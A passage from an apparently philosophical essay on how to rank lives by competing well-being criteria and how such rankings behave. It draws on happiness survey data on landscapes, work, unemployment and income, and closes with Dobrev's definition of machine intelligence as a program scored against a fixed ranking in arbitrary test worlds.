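Heylighen also raises the possibility that criteria do not simply add up. If we multiply the rescaled scores, the patient and the godfather both get 0, because each is worst on one criterion. The professor gets 0.016 and comes first. This result may suit the view that a good life needs some of everything, but it depends on giving the worst of the three lives exactly 0 on each criterion. Even if the godfather's net days were only slightly worse than the professor's, he would still get 0 despite his $50 million.

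Rescaling also makes the order of two lives depend on who else is in the comparison. Suppose w is 0.6, so the godfather leads the patient by 0.6 to 0.4. If we add a tycoon with 0 net days and $500 million, the godfather's rescaled money falls from 1 to 0.1 and his value falls to 0.06, while the patient still has 0.4. The patient now ranks above the godfather, although neither life has changed. The same weight now implies a price of about $67,000 for a day instead of $6,700. We can prevent this by fixing the price of a day directly, which also gives us a clearer idea of what we are claiming.

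In his definition of AI, Dobrev assumes that the ranking is given in advance, so the program never has to find the right criterion or weight. He says people get their ranking from instinct and education. This may explain why we have the weights we have, but two people with different upbringings can still disagree about how heavily to weigh a day in the mine.

Some philosophers object to putting a price on days at all. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, point out that representing a person's well-being by a single number makes two contentious assumptions: that every part of a life fits on one scale of value, and that no trade-off between the parts is objectionable in itself. On some views derived from Kant, respect for people forbids giving some of their interests a dollar value.

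London and Heidari build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which concerns what people are able to do and be. Under this approach, money matters to the extent that someone can turn it into such abilities. A two-storey house, for example, gives safe shelter to a person with strong legs but may not do so once she grows frail. Under this approach, everyone also has a claim to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life, and people are free to set their own priorities above that.

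We could also use the minimum, which London and Heidari use to judge whether AI systems benefit people, as a coarse first criterion for ranking lives. The professor probably meets it throughout life. The patient meets it in hardly any area after his accident, and the godfather falls below it when he loses his freedom. This puts the professor first without our having to decide how much of one good makes up for a lack of another. We still have to choose the areas and the minimum, and decide how much a few years below it should count against decades above it.

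### Partial rankings

Heylighen also doubts that anyone can fix weights exactly. He asks whether one criterion is three times as important as another, or one and a half times. Sometimes both answers give the same ranking. On the first rescaling, w is 0.6 if money is one and a half times as important as net days and 0.75 if it is three times as important, and the order is godfather, patient, professor in both cases.

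The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used this idea to defend partial rankings, in which one life ranks above another only if it does so under every weight that seems reasonable. Suppose people accept that a day is worth between $1,000 and $20,000. At every price in this range, the professor ranks below both the patient and the godfather, so he comes last. The patient ranks above the godfather at prices over $10,000 and below him at lower prices, so neither ranks above the other in the partial ranking. If people narrow the range to between $1,000 and $5,000, the ranking becomes complete.

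Dominance is the extreme case, in which every weight counts as reasonable and a day may be worth one cent or a billion dollars. A partial ranking based on a narrower range of weights can order many more pairs of lives, but it is only as good as the reasons for excluding the other weights.

Sen gave two reasons for accepting incomplete rankings. The practical one is that we can use the comparisons we are sure of now, without waiting to settle the rest. The more basic one is that an idea such as well-being may itself be ambiguous, in which case an accurate account should preserve the ambiguity. So a complete ranking of the three men might be more precise than the facts allow.

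Critics worry that gaps leave people unable to choose. Sen answered with the story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Either haystack is much better than starving, so the donkey should eat one even if it can't rank them. We can likewise choose any option that isn't worse than another available one. This works for a single choice, but a series of such choices can go wrong. Suppose we can't rank the patient's life against the godfather's, or the godfather's against a slightly worse version of the patient's. Someone who exchanged the first for the second and then the second for the third would end up with a life clearly worse than the one she started with. To avoid this, she has to remember what she has already given up.

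### Parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that every gap of this kind is a failure of comparison. The usual conclusion from the small improvement argument about Raz's lawyer and clarinetist is that we cannot compare the two careers. Chang instead concludes from it that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

Chang supports this by comparing artists. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter. She imagines a series of painters that starts with the bad one and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang thinks that such a small improvement in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, we can compare Mozart with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. But neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and the small improvement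 argument shows that they are not exactly equal.

We could construct a similar series for the professor and the godfather. It would start with a petty thief whose life went clearly worse than the professor's and end with the godfather, and each man would have a slightly more successful career than the one before. If Chang is right, we can compare the godfather with the professor, and their lives may be on a par.

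Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet after enough removals no heap is left. Perhaps the ability to compare also fades gradually, without stopping at any one painter. Chang denies that the two cases are alike. She argues that people are usually content to settle a borderline heap arbitrarily, but think there is still something to resolve when they compare two very different careers. Her opponents can reply that people are less willing to decide arbitrarily about careers because more depends on a career than on a heap.

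If two lives are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so a ranking that uses only ≽ leaves them unranked, just as it would if they were incomparable. To record the difference, we would need to add another relation. Parity is also not transitive. The professor's life and a slightly better version of it could both be on a par with the godfather's without being on a par with each other. We cannot represent this by giving each life a single number, because lives with the same number are equal.

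### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

We could also use majority rule, ranking one life above another if it does better on most criteria. Net days and money put every pair in opposite orders, so using only those two would leave every pair tied. The next table uses three criteria from the earlier examples, assuming that the patient is unconscious and that the godfather hated the mine.

| Criterion | Order of the lives |
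|---|---|
| Fewest unpleasant days | Patient (0), godfather (4,000), professor (6,000) |
| Most money | Godfather ($50 million), professor ($2 million), patient ($0) |
| Most enjoyable resort days minus hated mine days | Professor (12), patient (0), godfather (−1,980) |

The patient ranks above the godfather on two of the three criteria, the godfather ranks above the professor on two, and the professor ranks above the patient on two. Each criterion ranks the three lives consistently, but combining them by majority rule produces a cycle and therefore no overall ranking.

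The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. In terms of lives, his theorem concerns any rule that turns the orders given by finitely many criteria into one complete and transitive ranking of at least three lives. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever orders the criteria produce.
- If every criterion puts life A above life B, so does the overall ranking.
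- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B.
- No single criterion always decides the overall order.

Each of the earlier rules fails a different requirement in the theorem. Dominance meets the four conditions, but its ranking isn't complete. Under strict priority, the first criterion decides the order unless it produces a tie. Weighting breaks the third condition, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

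That condition makes two demands. Other lives must not affect the order of A and B, and nothing about A and B may affect it except their order on each criterion. Suppose we fix the price of a day at $15,000. The professor's extra 2,010 net days are worth about $30 million, which is less than the godfather's extra $48 million, so the godfather ranks higher. If the godfather had only $20 million, the professor would rank higher, even though the godfather would still be richer and the professor would still have more net days. A fixed price therefore breaks the second demand but not the first, since no third life affected the order. The tycoon's effect on the patient and the godfather broke both.

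The ban on using the size of a difference makes sense if we can't compare sizes. Sen showed that measuring each criterion carefully on its own scale is not enough to escape Arrow's result. We might know that the gap between 0 and 1,000 net days is twice the gap between 0 and 500, and know the same about dollars, but we also need to compare a gap in days with a gap in dollars. Once we can, the ban is no longer justified, and weighting can meet the other conditions.

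Arrow had voters in mind, and his theorem is less troubling when applied to criteria. A dictator wrongs the other voters, but criteria can't be wronged, and a hedonist thinks pleasure alone should decide how lives are ranked. It is also hard to compare how strongly two people feel, while one person often has a fair idea of how much pay she would give up for a week's holiday. Still, that amount shows what trade she would accept, and only on some theories of well-being does it determine what the holiday was worth to her.

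### Doubt between theories

So far we have combined goods that all count. Someone may instead think that only one theory of well-being is true but be unsure which. A common proposal is to weight each theory by how likely she thinks it is to be true (her credence in it) and rank lives by their expected value.

Suppose she is divided between hedonism and Raz's view that well-being consists in the successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. The hedonist figures below are the earlier balances of pleasant over unpleasant days. The figures for Raz's view are 1 for success in worthwhile goals and 0 for none.

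| Life | Hedonism | Raz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0 | 0 |
| Professor | 3,000 | 1 |
| Godfather | 6,000 | 0 |

If she is 99% confident in Raz's view and 1% in hedonism, the professor's expected value is about 31 and the godfather's is 60. The godfather comes first, even though she is nearly certain of a theory that ranks the professor first. This result depends on the units we chose. If we gave the professor 10,000 for achieving his goals instead of 1, the ranking under Raz's view would stay the same, but the professor's expected value would be far higher than the godfather's. We can't use either theory to work out how many pleasant days are worth as much as a proof, because under each theory the other's good doesn't matter in itself.

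Philosophers have mainly studied this problem for moral theories. Ted Lockhart suggested making the range between the best and worst options the same for every theory. Under hedonism, the professor then scores 0.5 and the godfather 1, while their scores under Raz's view don't change. The professor ranks first unless the credence in hedonism is above two thirds.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. For these three lives, that puts the professor first unless the person ranking them has a credence in hedonism above about 63%. At a credence of 65%, equalising the range would put the professor first, while equalising the variance would put the godfather first.

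Both methods depend on which lives we include. Suppose we add someone who spends 29,200 pleasant days on Nozick's experience machine and achieves nothing worthwhile. When we equalise the ranges, the difference between the professor and the godfather becomes a small part of hedonism's range, so the godfather ranks above the professor only if her credence in hedonism exceeds about 91%. We could avoid an arbitrary choice by including every possible life, but hedonism may set no upper limit on how good a life can be, in which case it has no range to equalise.

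A deeper objection is that theories may differ in how much is at stake. These three lives might differ enormously on one theory and be almost equally good on another. Normalising the scores erases this contrast by making the small differences count as much as the large ones. Defenders can answer that we have no neutral unit in which to call the differences small, and that treating the theories equally is the fairest response to our ignorance. This answer is reasonable when a theory gives no way to compare the size of its differences with those of other theories. It is harder to accept for two versions of hedonism that use the same unit and differ only on how bad the mine was.

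Some theories don't provide numbers suitable for averaging. If a theory only puts lives in order, we can't average it with another, and if we treat the theories' rankings as votes, Arrow's theorem applies again. A theory with strict priorities would instead dominate the average. If someone had a credence of 1% in the view that Shakespeare is infinitely better than animal pleasure, that view would determine every comparison in which the amount of Shakespeare differs.

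Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the simpler policy of following the moral theory that seems most likely to be true. This removes the need for a common unit. But suppose her credence is 40% in hedonism, which ranks the godfather first, and 30% in each of two other theories, which both put the professor far ahead. She would have to rank the godfather first even though she thinks it 60% likely that the professor's life was better. The result could also change if she divided hedonism into two versions and gave each 20%.

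None of these methods changes how well a life went. If hedonism is true and the figures are right, the godfather's life was better than the professor's, whatever anyone believes about Raz's theory. Averaging is more useful to someone who must choose a life or a policy without knowing which theory is true.

Even then, she may not need a common unit for every pair. The professor does better than the patient on both theories in the table, so he ranks higher whatever her credences are. The godfather does better than the patient on hedonism and ties with him on Raz's view, so he ranks above the patient if she gives hedonism any credence. Only the order of the professor and the godfather depends on how she compares a pleasant day with a proof.

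## Checking how far real rankings change

Dobrev invented his three lives to show that the criterion matters, so their order changes with the criterion as much as the order of any three lives could. The order of real lives may change much less. If people who earn more also have more pleasant days and think better of their lives, most people will rank in the same order under most criteria, and the choice of criterion will seldom matter.

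Researchers ask large numbers of people how they feel at particular moments, how satisfied they are with their lives and how much money they have. No survey records how someone felt at every step from birth to death, but we can use these answers to check how well pleasant places, labour and money match other ways of judging a life.

In *The Four Qualities of Life*, Veenhoven describes how Zapf proposed in 1984 the term "dissonance" for people who live in good conditions but are unhappy with their lives, and "adaptation" for people who live in bad conditions but are content. Veenhoven does not find these terms very useful. He also warns against trusting a criterion just because it is objective, since we can measure a person's income exactly and still disagree about its value.

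### Pleasant places

Dobrev's first criterion assumes that it is good to be in a Swiss resort. MacKerron and Mourato (2013), in *Happiness is greater in natural environments*, tested a similar idea with a phone app called Mappiness. The app prompted users at random moments, twice a day by default, to rate their happiness on a slider from 0 to 100. Users also reported what they were doing and who was with them, and the phone recorded their location. In six months, about 22,000 people in the UK sent 1.14 million usable reports.

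MacKerron and Mourato compared each person's reports only with other reports by the same person, so differences in temperament could not explain the results. They also allowed for the weather, the time of day, what people were doing and who they were with. People were about 6 points happier outdoors on the coast than outdoors in a city, and 2.7 points happier in mountains, moors and heathland, the closest British equivalent of a Swiss resort.

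The mountain figure is among the least certain, because it rests on only 410 reports. It shrank and lost statistical significance when MacKerron and Mourato looked only at weekends and public holidays, so time off may explain part of it. When they separated users by age, only the older ones were happier in the mountains.

Other circumstances matter much more than the landscape. According to the same model, someone watching birds with friends on a heath on a hot, sunny Sunday would be about 26 points happier than someone commuting alone through a city on a cold, grey weekday morning. The heath accounts for less than 3 of those points. Being ill in bed lowers happiness by about 20 points. If Dobrev's patient were conscious and felt as these users did when ill, the mountains would offset only about a seventh of that loss. Even a seventh is a generous estimate, because MacKerron and Mourato measured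 the effect of landscape only on people who were outdoors.

*Happiness is Greater in More Scenic Locations* (2019) comes closer to Dobrev's idea, because it concerns beauty and not just nature. It combines reports from the same app with ratings that players of an online game gave to photographs taken across England. People were happier in more scenic places, including built-up ones, even after allowing for green space and the income of local residents.

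These figures compare moments within a life, whereas a ranking compares different lives. Everyone could feel better on the coast than in town even if people who live by the sea were no happier than anyone else, perhaps because they had stopped noticing the view. The app's users were also unusual, in that two thirds were under 35 and their median household income was almost twice the national figure. Resort days are some evidence of pleasure, but too weak to show that the patient's life was more pleasant than the professor's.

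### Hours of work

Dobrev's other example, labour in a coal mine, assumes that work is bad for the person who does it. *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) uses 1.3 million reports from 20,946 people with jobs, collected through the Mappiness app. Users could report several activities at once. After allowing for other activities and differences between people, working lowered happiness by 5.4 points compared with not working. Of the 40 activities listed, only being ill in bed lowered happiness more. Working also lowered how relaxed people felt by 9.3 points.

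The drop in happiness was about 6.5 points for people at their workplace but 2.9 for people working at home. People who chatted while they worked were about as happy as when they were not working. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments when people felt equally relaxed, the drop shrank to 0.8 points, which suggests that most of the unpleasantness of work has to do with tension.

Bryson and MacKerron suspected that work would look even worse in the general population, because their users were richer than average and probably had better jobs. Yet work lowered happiness less among people with household incomes below £12,000 than among people on middling incomes. Perhaps the poorer group valued the pay more, or had less enjoyable free time to give up. It is hard to predict from these users how people in jobs such as coal mining feel at work.

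Two people can work the same hours and feel very different, like the fit miner and the frail one. It is harder to tell whether people with less work have better lives.

### People with and without jobs

Someone who loses her job no longer spends time on one of the least pleasant activities on the list. But IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* reports that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives in all 21 countries covered by a European survey, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

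Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, asked whether unemployed people's days are also worse. In 2008 they interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. Each person divided the previous day into episodes and rated four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings during each one, from 0 to 10. Net affect is the average pleasant rating minus the average unpleasant rating. To calculate it for the whole day, they weighted each episode by its length.

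*Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2020) makes a similar comparison for 3,389 employed and 123 unemployed people in the UK. Participants kept diaries in 2014 and 2015, usually for one weekday and one weekend day, and rated how much they enjoyed each episode from 1 to 7.

| Country and measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7.11 | 4.58 |
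| Germany: net affect over the day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Germany: monthly household income | €2,974 | €888 |
| UK: life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7.63 | 6.23 |
| UK: feeling that what one does is worthwhile, 0 to 10 | 7.77 | 6.80 |
| UK: enjoyment over the day, 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.47 |
| UK: monthly household income, adjusted for household size | £2,093 | £991 |

The German employees were far more satisfied with their lives and had far more money than the unemployed, but their days were no more pleasant. In the British figures, the employed rank above the unemployed on life satisfaction, worthwhile activity and income, but below them on enjoyment.

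The German unemployed felt worse than the employed during nearly every shared activity, including meals and watching television. They made up for this by spending their time differently. They did no paid work, during which the employed had a net affect of only 2.72, and they spent almost twice as long with friends and other company. The arithmetic resembles Simpson's paradox. In the UK, the unemployed did not clearly feel worse during the same activities. Both groups scored 5.54 at weekends, so the difference came entirely from weekdays.

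These comparisons use means over waking hours, and totals can give a different order. The German employees were awake about 50 minutes longer each day than the unemployed. Multiplying net affect by hours awake gives about 69 for the employed and 66 for the unemployed, so the tie becomes a small lead for the employed.

In the UK, the order by daily totals depends on which rating we treat as zero, even when people's answers stay the same. The employed were awake for about 15.7 hours a day and the unemployed for 15.0. If the lowest rating, 1, counts as no pleasure, the employed come first, with a total of 67.5 against 66.9 for the unemployed. If the middle rating, 4, counts as neutral, the unemployed come first, with 22.0 against 20.3.

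Hoang and Knabe also checked whether other differences between the groups explained the results. Adjusting for age, sex, education and family reduced the unemployed people's advantage in enjoyment only slightly, but also adjusting for household income reduced it almost to zero, so it is doubtful that unemployment by itself makes days more enjoyable. The unemployed people's disadvantage in life satisfaction was still 0.94 points. These adjustments do not remove the reversal, because a ranking compares lives as people actually lead them, and unemployed people usually do have less money.

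Both surveys also have sampling weaknesses. Only about 15% of the unemployed people Knabe and colleagues approached took part, and these participants received €10 while the employees received nothing. The British survey was nationally representative but included few unemployed people, so the small difference in enjoyment it found is uncertain.

Hoang and Knabe review other studies, whose results are mixed. Krueger and Mueller found that Americans who had recently lost their jobs felt sadder over the day as a whole than full-time employees, but no less happy. Dolan and colleagues used later data from the same American survey, included a wider range of people and combined the negative feelings into one score. They found lower life evaluations among the unemployed but no difference in daily feelings. In France, Flèche and Smith found that days were less unpleasant for unemployed men than for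 employed men, but found no difference among women. So the gap in life satisfaction is much better established than any gap in daily feelings.

More recent research suggests why people may value a job they do not enjoy. Wolf, Metzing and Lucas (2022), in *Experienced Well-Being and Labor Market Status*, found that unemployed people in Germany had more pleasurable minutes in a day. Work was among the activities most likely to be unpleasant, but it was also among the most meaningful. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025), in *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, found that the effect of unemployment also depends on people's job prospects. Those who expected to find another job became more satisfied with their leisure than people who stayed in work, while the life satisfaction of those with poor prospects fell especially sharply.

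The diaries also contain some evidence about desires. About a quarter of the German unemployed looked for work on the day they described, for more than two hours on average, and they rated this the least pleasant of their activities. If they searched by choice, they presumably wanted a job for reasons other than enjoying the work. A desire theorist could then count their unemployment as a loss even though their days were as pleasant as anyone's. Some may have searched only because their benefits depended on it, so this is weaker evidence than asking them directly what they wanted.

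### Income

In the British data, life satisfaction rises with income and daily enjoyment falls. Among people alike in employment and the other respects that Hoang and Knabe measured, doubling household income was associated with about 0.21 more points of life satisfaction and 0.12 fewer points of enjoyment. The fall in enjoyment is less certain, because it almost disappeared when Hoang and Knabe used income in pounds instead of its logarithm, though it came back when they left out the richest and poorest 5%.

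American evidence about income and feelings has also changed. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that people's daily feelings stopped improving above an income of about $75,000 a year, although their evaluations of their lives continued to rise. Killingsworth later found no such limit in reports of people's momentary feelings. In 2023 Killingsworth and Kahneman published a joint analysis with Mellers.

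In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) reports that the three researchers concluded that happiness rises on average by the same amount with each doubling of income, but that among the unhappiest 20% of people the rise flattens above $100,000 a year. Arslan doubts this threshold because the researchers took it from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data. They also fitted separate lines to incomes below and above $100,000 without requiring the lines to meet, so happiness among the unhappiest 15% appears to jump at exactly $100,000, which does not fit their explanation. This objection does not affect the finding about the average rise.

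But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites studies that found no relation between income and daily happiness in the American Time Use Survey or in a large German panel. So richer people's daily feelings may be better than poorer people's, the same or worse, depending on the survey and the analysis. Richer people score higher more consistently on life evaluations.

This affects any attempt to use survey data to price a day, or any other good. In Hoang and Knabe's analysis, unemployment was associated with the same loss of life satisfaction as dividing a household's income by more than 20. Measured by life satisfaction, then, a job might be worth an enormous amount of money. We can't calculate a price from enjoyment in the same way, because people with higher incomes enjoyed their days less, so no rise in income would make up for a loss of enjoyment. Any price we calculate therefore depends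 on which measure we choose, and on a correlation that may have other causes.

### The claim that theories agree in practice

Some utilitarians think the choice between hedonism, desire theories and objective lists makes little practical difference. People mostly want things that are worth having, they tend to be happier when they get what they want, and they learn to want what they have enjoyed. If so, a policy that does well on one theory will usually do well on the others, and philosophers need unusual cases, such as the experience machine, to separate the theories.

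We can test part of this claim with the British figures, because daily enjoyment is close to what hedonists care about and life satisfaction is what life satisfaction theorists care about. If the two measures agree in practice, the same kinds of people should do well on both.

| Comparison between otherwise similar people | Life satisfaction | Daily enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
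| People in their mid-forties compared with younger and older adults | Lower | Lower |
| Married or cohabiting people compared with others | Higher | About the same |
| People with higher incomes | Higher | Lower |
| Unemployed people compared with employed people | Lower | About the same |

The two measures agree about sex and age but disagree about income. For marriage and work, one measure shows a clear gap and the other doesn't. The work comparison is between people with similar incomes, so it leaves out the unemployed people's small lead in enjoyment. Unlike an experience machine, work, marriage and money take up a large part of most people's lives, and governments make policies about all three.

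Suppose a government is considering funding a scheme that puts unemployed people into ordinary jobs. If the differences between the groups are a fair guide to its effects, the scheme would make people richer, more satisfied with their lives and more inclined to think their activities worthwhile. It would not make their days more enjoyable, and might make them slightly less so. A hedonist would therefore have to justify the scheme by its other effects, such as the taxes the new employees pay.

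The claim that the theories agree does better with policies that prevent great harms. Being ill in bed lowered people's happiness by far more than any other activity in the Mappiness data. Most people also want to avoid illness, and it interferes with friendship, achievement and nearly everything else on an objective list. Defenders of the claim could say that such cases matter most because policies can do the most good there. This defence is reasonable for choosing among health programmes, but less helpful for ranking the lives of people who are mostly healthy and differ in how they spend their time.

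The test is also incomplete. A survey question about life satisfaction does not measure how many of a person's desires she has fulfilled, and the British question about worthwhile activities covers only a small part of an objective list. A desire theory and an objective list might agree with each other more closely than either agrees with hedonism. The figures are therefore mainly evidence that it makes a practical difference whether we judge lives by pleasure or by the person's own verdict.

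### From groups to pairs

Even if two measures ranked every group in the same order, they could still disagree about many pairs of people, because people within a group vary a great deal. We can estimate this variation from the standard errors that Hoang and Knabe report. If we picked one employed and one unemployed person at random, the employed person would be more satisfied in roughly two pairs out of three, and the unemployed person would have the more enjoyable days in about 55 pairs out of 100.

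The same is true of single moments. Average happiness is 6 points higher on the coast than in the city, but reports typically differ from the overall mean by about 20 points. A random moment on the coast would then be happier than a random moment in the city only about 58% of the time.

To compare two measures across all pairs, we can use the correlation between them, a number that is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If the scores follow a bell-shaped pattern and r is their correlation, the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order is

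½ + arcsin(r)/π,

where arcsin(r) is in radians. When r is 0, the measures agree about half of all pairs, as two coin tosses would.

Knabe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between life satisfaction and net affect in their German sample. By the formula, the two measures rank only about 60% of pairs of people in the same order. In the other 40%, the person who is more satisfied with life had the less pleasant day. Two measures would need a correlation of about 0.95 to agree on about 90% of pairs. Psychologists would not dismiss a correlation of 0.32, though, and it fits the claim that satisfied people tend to feel better.

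A large gap on one measure makes a reversal less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose one person's life satisfaction is two standard deviations above another's, which in the British survey would be nearly 5 points on the 0-to-10 scale. With a correlation of 0.32, there is still about a 32% chance that the more satisfied person had the less pleasant day.

The 40% figure may be somewhat too high for the general population. Nearly half the people in the German sample were unemployed, and they differed greatly from the rest in life satisfaction but not at all in net affect. This probably lowered the correlation between the two measures.

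People's circumstances also predict their scores poorly. Employment, income, age, sex, education and family together accounted for 7% of the variation in life satisfaction in the UK and 3% of the variation in enjoyment. By the same formula, ranking people by the life satisfaction these facts predict would put about 59% of pairs in the right order. With this method of prediction, ranking people by income alone cannot match the order of their life satisfaction any better.

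### Measurement error and true reversals

Some of the 40% must be due to error. Each German described a single day, which may have been unusually good or bad, while the life satisfaction question covered life as a whole. A man who had a toothache that day might appear to have a satisfying but unpleasant life even though he usually enjoys himself.

Knabe and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were during each episode, which is another way of measuring how the same day felt. The correlation between this and net affect was 0.73, so two measures of nearly the same thing put roughly 24% of pairs in opposite orders. This comparison does not show the effect of unusual days, because both measures covered the same day.

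Suppose that 60% of the variation in each measure reflects lasting differences between people, and the other 40% is random error. Correcting for that error raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.53 (0.32 divided by 0.6). The share of reversed pairs falls from 40% to 32%, so most of the reversals would be real.

For only 10% of pairs to be truly reversed, the corrected correlation would have to be 0.95, and about two thirds of the variation in each measure would have to be error. That much error is possible in a one-day diary but harder to believe of the life satisfaction question. If 60% of the variation in life satisfaction is genuine, more than 80% of the variation in net affect would have to be error. Repeated measurements could settle the matter. Mappiness users sent more than 50 reports each on average, so a single bad day would barely affect their averages. If someone also asked them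 about life satisfaction several times and many pairs were still reversed, random error would be a poor explanation.

Repeating the questions would not remove errors that always go in the same direction, as when one person rates a feeling 9 that another would rate 6. Knabe and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by counting the share of the day in which a person's strongest feeling was unpleasant, which depends only on how she orders her feelings. Richard Layard objected that two people with the same feelings could still get different results if one uses high numbers for pleasant feelings and the other uses them for unpleasant ones. George Loewenstein pointed out that the wording matters too. If a questionnaire asked whether people felt "ecstatic" instead of "happy", they would give lower ratings for the same mood, and an unpleasant feeling would more often get the highest rating.

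Errors of this kind could also affect whole groups. If long-term unemployed people get used to expecting less from a day, they might give a 7 to an afternoon that an employee would give a 6. Their days would then look better in the diaries than they felt. In Knabe and colleagues' explanation, the ratings are accurate. They think unemployed people get used to their new routine and come to enjoy it, but still believe that a person should have a job. That belief may not occur to them during a meal or a walk, but a question about life as a whole brings it to mind.

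Veenhoven argues that people mostly base their overall satisfaction on how they usually feel, because a life has too many aspects to compare with an ideal one by one. If so, the two kinds of question should give similar results. The German unemployed are hard to explain this way because their days were as pleasant as those of the employed, but they rated their lives 2.5 points lower.

If Knabe and colleagues are right, more accurate measurement would not remove this disagreement. An unemployed man could agree that he had enjoyed himself as much as his employed neighbour and still rate his life 4 out of 10 because he had wanted to be useful.

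## Defining machine intelligence by one fixed ranking

Dobrev defines artificial intelligence as a program that copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary world. A program copes well if its life ranks high, and somebody chooses the ranking before that life begins. The program cannot choose a different standard, as an unemployed man can when he rejects someone else's idea of a good life and rates his own life differently.

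In his 2004 paper, Dobrev argued that we can't expect a program to cope well unless it knows what coping well is. He picked a simple ranking, good observations minus bad ones, though his definition would also work with other rankings. In the newsgroup exchange of 2000, he had suggested that an intelligent machine should be a good student whose aim in life is to satisfy its teacher, who could then introduce more complicated goals.

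Dobrev also wanted to separate intelligence from knowledge. To pass Alan Turing's test, a machine must converse so well that we can't tell it from a human, so it needs a language and some education. Dobrev's program starts with no knowledge but has time to learn. In his 2009 slides, he counted a baby as intelligent, along with a professor, because we know how to make a professor from an average baby.

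According to the slides, the world is arbitrary because the real one is too complicated to simulate and a general problem is often simpler than a special case. The 2004 definition still leaves out worlds that are too complicated for a human and worlds in which a mistake can ruin the rest of a life. Worlds in which actions make no difference are also no use as a test, since every program does equally well in them.

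### A choice between two days

Suppose a program lives for 100 steps and at each step chooses either a day at a resort or a paid shift in a mine. If we rank lives by places, a resort day scores 1 and a mine shift −1. If we rank them by money, a shift scores 1 and a resort day 0. A human in the same world takes 60 resort days and 40 shifts.

One program always chooses the resort and another always chooses the mine. A learner receives the score after each step, tries each option once, and then repeats whichever scored higher.

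| Life | Resort days | Mine shifts | Score by places | Score by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Resort program | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mine program | 0 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Learner, when places count | 99 | 1 | 98 | – |
| Learner, when money counts | 1 | 99 | – | 99 |

To pass, a program must score at least as high as the human. The learner passes under both rankings, but the resort program passes only when ranked by places, and the mine program only when ranked by money. In this world, then, which of those two counts as intelligent depends on the ranking.

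Yet the learner never comes first. Ranked by places, the resort program beats it 100 to 98, because the learner spent a day finding out what the mine was like. Few people would call the resort program more intelligent, since it would keep choosing the resort however badly that scored. A single score in a single world can't show this difference.

### Mistakes that can't be put right

The learner's method works only if it can leave the mine. If the entrance collapsed behind anyone who went in, the learner would spend one day at the resort and 99 in the mine, a score of −98 by places. It could avoid this only if it knew about the mine beforehand, and Dobrev's program starts with no knowledge.

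Dobrev (2013), in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, defines a fatal error as entering a group of states that the program can never leave and in which it does worse than outside. His alternative definition is any step that lowers the best result the program can still expect.

These definitions differ when life is short. In the 100-step world without the collapse, the best possible score by places is 100, but it falls to 98 after one mine shift. The shift is therefore a fatal error under the definition based on the best possible score, even though the program can leave the mine the next day. Dobrev accepts that in a finite life an ordinary mistake can be as bad as a fatal one, because there may be no time to make up for it.

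If no error is fatal, an endless life gives a program as much time to learn as it needs, which makes the definition too generous. In his 2005 paper, Dobrev described a program that plays at random until it wins a game and then repeats the winning moves forever. If the world always responds to the same moves in the same way, this program does perfectly wherever a win is possible. But it might play chess at random for longer than anyone could wait before its first win. Dobrev compares such programs to a robot that needs a thousand years to learn to sweep a floor.

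### Test worlds and a pass mark

The 2005 paper replaces the endless life with one of 100 games, each at most 1,000 steps long. It also removes the human from the definition. A program's success in a world is its average score per game, with 1 for a victory, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The paper defines AI as any program whose average success over a fixed set of worlds is more than 0.7. A program that averaged 60 victories, 20 draws and 20 losses would score exactly 0.7 and so would not qualify.

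Each world is a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that receives the program's actions and produces what the program observes. Dobrev limited the machines' size to 20, where size is the number of internal states plus an amount for randomness. All the machines have equal weight, but many different machines produce the same simple world, so simple worlds count for more. This reflects Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

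Nobody could run a program in all these worlds. Even with the smallest possible alphabet, there are 200¹⁰⁰ machines with 20 states and no randomness. Dobrev therefore proposed testing programs in a random sample. He guessed that the best possible program would average about 0.8, so he set the pass mark at 0.7. One could write a program that calculates the best strategy, but the universe would end before it had calculated its first move.

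*The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2018) sets out a later version with 1,000 worlds, up to 1,000 games in each, and much larger machines. This version excludes worlds in which the program always wins or always loses, whatever it does. It now allows fatal errors, because each world is a separate life and a few ruined lives have little effect on the average.

The pass mark is still 0.7, but dropping the worlds where actions make no difference changes how hard it is to reach. Suppose these were 40% of the original worlds, and every program averaged ½ in them. A program would then have needed to average about 0.83 in the other worlds to reach 0.7 overall. With the 40% removed, it needs an average of only 0.7 in the worlds that remain. But the larger machines may make those worlds harder, so we can't tell which version is stricter overall. Dobrev calls the pass mark arbitrary and says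 he would change it if it proved far from the human level.

### Luck and skill

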